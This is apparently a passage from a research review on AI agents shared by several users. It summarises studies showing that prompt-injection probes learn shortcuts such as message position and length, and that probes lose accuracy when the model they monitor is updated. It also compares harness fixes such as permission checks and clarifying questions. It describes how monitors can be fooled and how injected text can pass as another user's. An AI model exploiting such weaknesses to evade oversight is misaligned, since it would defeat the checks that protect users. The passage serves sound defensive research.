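A probe learns anything that separates its training examples, including features unrelated to what a monitor is meant to detect. Two 2026 studies found this problem in probes for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested six open models. Standard prompt-injection probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in applications included in their training data. But a classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length, without any input from the model, reached 0.96 to 0.98. The attacks appeared at predictable moments and made the text longer.

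The researchers then replayed the same moments without the attack. The standard probes raised a false alarm in a median of 80% of cases, and in 98% when a harmless notice had the same formatting as the attack. Adding examples like these to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In unfamiliar applications, detection varied more between models.

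*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports a similar problem with malicious banners in screenshots. The probe scored 0.998, but banners of scrambled text also set it off, and its scores did not reliably separate these from the real attacks. The test had only 20 attacks, so the probe may still have picked up some of their meaning. For attacks hidden in text, four measures of length and position separated the cases perfectly, while the probes scored only 0.71 and 0.77. One of those measures compares each prompt with its clean version, which would not exist in real use.

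A binding probe could learn similar shortcuts. If Ana always speaks first and always has permission to delete files, a probe may learn to label the first speaker's requests as permitted. Testing the probe on the same conversations with Ana's and Ben's permissions swapped would expose this. Ravulapalli and colleagues' test is strong evidence because it likewise changes only one thing, the noun in the question.

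A failed probe can also mislead. In *Before the Choice* (2026), one type of probe could not reliably identify labels that the prompt stated outright, so its failure on harder questions is weak evidence of what the model does or doesn't represent.

Even a good probe can lose accuracy when the model it monitors is updated. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and applied it to later versions as the model learned to code through reinforcement learning. The probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while that of probes retrained on each version fell only to 79%. A company would need to retest its monitors whenever it updates its model.

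### Repairs outside the model

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have. These customers can still change the software around the model. The table shows which errors four such changes could prevent if Ana and Ben share an agent.

| Error | Separate role for each user | Software that checks identity and permissions | Restating the binding | Asking when unsure |
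|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes Ben's message for Ana's | If the model uses the labels | Yes | Possibly | If the agent has doubts |
| The agent gives Ana's permission to Ben | No | Yes | Often | If the agent has doubts |
| The agent knows that Ben may not delete files, but deletes them | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Ben types on Ana's unlocked laptop | No | Only with a new login | No | Unlikely |
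| Ana's request fits two folders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ana names one folder, but the agent deletes another that she may also delete | No | No | Possibly | If the agent has doubts |

**Separate roles** would label each message with the account that wrote it, but Yang and colleagues could not test them, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Models distinguished system text from user text better when Wang and colleagues put a gap between the two, and filling in a role at every turn reduced echoing. However, Kale and Vishwanath cite studies in which models represented injected text as coming from the role it imitated. If Ben writes in Ana's style, a model may therefore attribute his message to her even when it is labeled correctly.

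Software checks cover the most errors because they don't depend on the model's bindings. The harness records which account sent the request and can refuse a delete command if that account has read-only access. The best evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' simulated shop, where an address check prevented any changes to the wrong account without reducing the number of completed tasks.

The harness must still match each command to the user whose request it serves. If Ana and Ben both have open requests and the agent issues one delete command, a harness that relies on the agent to identify the requester is exposed to the same binding errors. Giving each user a separate session with only that user's credentials avoids this problem but makes it harder for the agent to coordinate their work. A permission check also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong Alex if the user is allowed to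 email both.

**Restating a binding** just before the model needs it helps when the information is in the context but the model retrieves the wrong item. Ravulapalli and colleagues inserted the probe's reading into the prompt before the question, which raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models. DeepSeek-Coder, which steering had barely helped, improved from 28% to 69%, but OLMo-2-7B-Instruct fell from 94% to 89%. Restating a wrong binding lowered every model's accuracy.

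The source of the reminder therefore matters. An agent that writes its own reminder may repeat its mistake, and reminders can cause new confusion, as they did when the echoing agents copied identity reminders into their messages. A harness could instead take "Ben: read-only" from the permission records and put it next to Ben's message. The password results support this approach, since naming the owner in the same sentence almost eliminated misuse. Nobody has tested this combination with permissions that change during a conversation.

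**Asking when unsure** is the only one of the four remedies that resolves an ambiguous request. It can also prevent a misbinding, but only if there is some sign of doubt, because an agent that has confidently attributed Ana's permission to Ben has no reason to ask. That sign could be a probe result that conflicts with the agent's choice or a nearly even split of probability between two candidates.

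An agent that asks too many questions would be tiresome to use, as with the entity-resolution gate that cut completed runs by more than half. As a made-up example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and misbinds something in 1% of them. A monitor that catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions would ask 585 questions. About 15% of the questions (90) would involve a real error. Users might soon start approving everything. Limiting questions to deletions, payments and messages to outsiders would help.

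The agent also has to ask the right person. If it asks Ben, "Do you really want to delete these files?", he will say yes, because he does. The agent could prevent the error by checking with Ana or in the permission records whether Ben is allowed to delete them.
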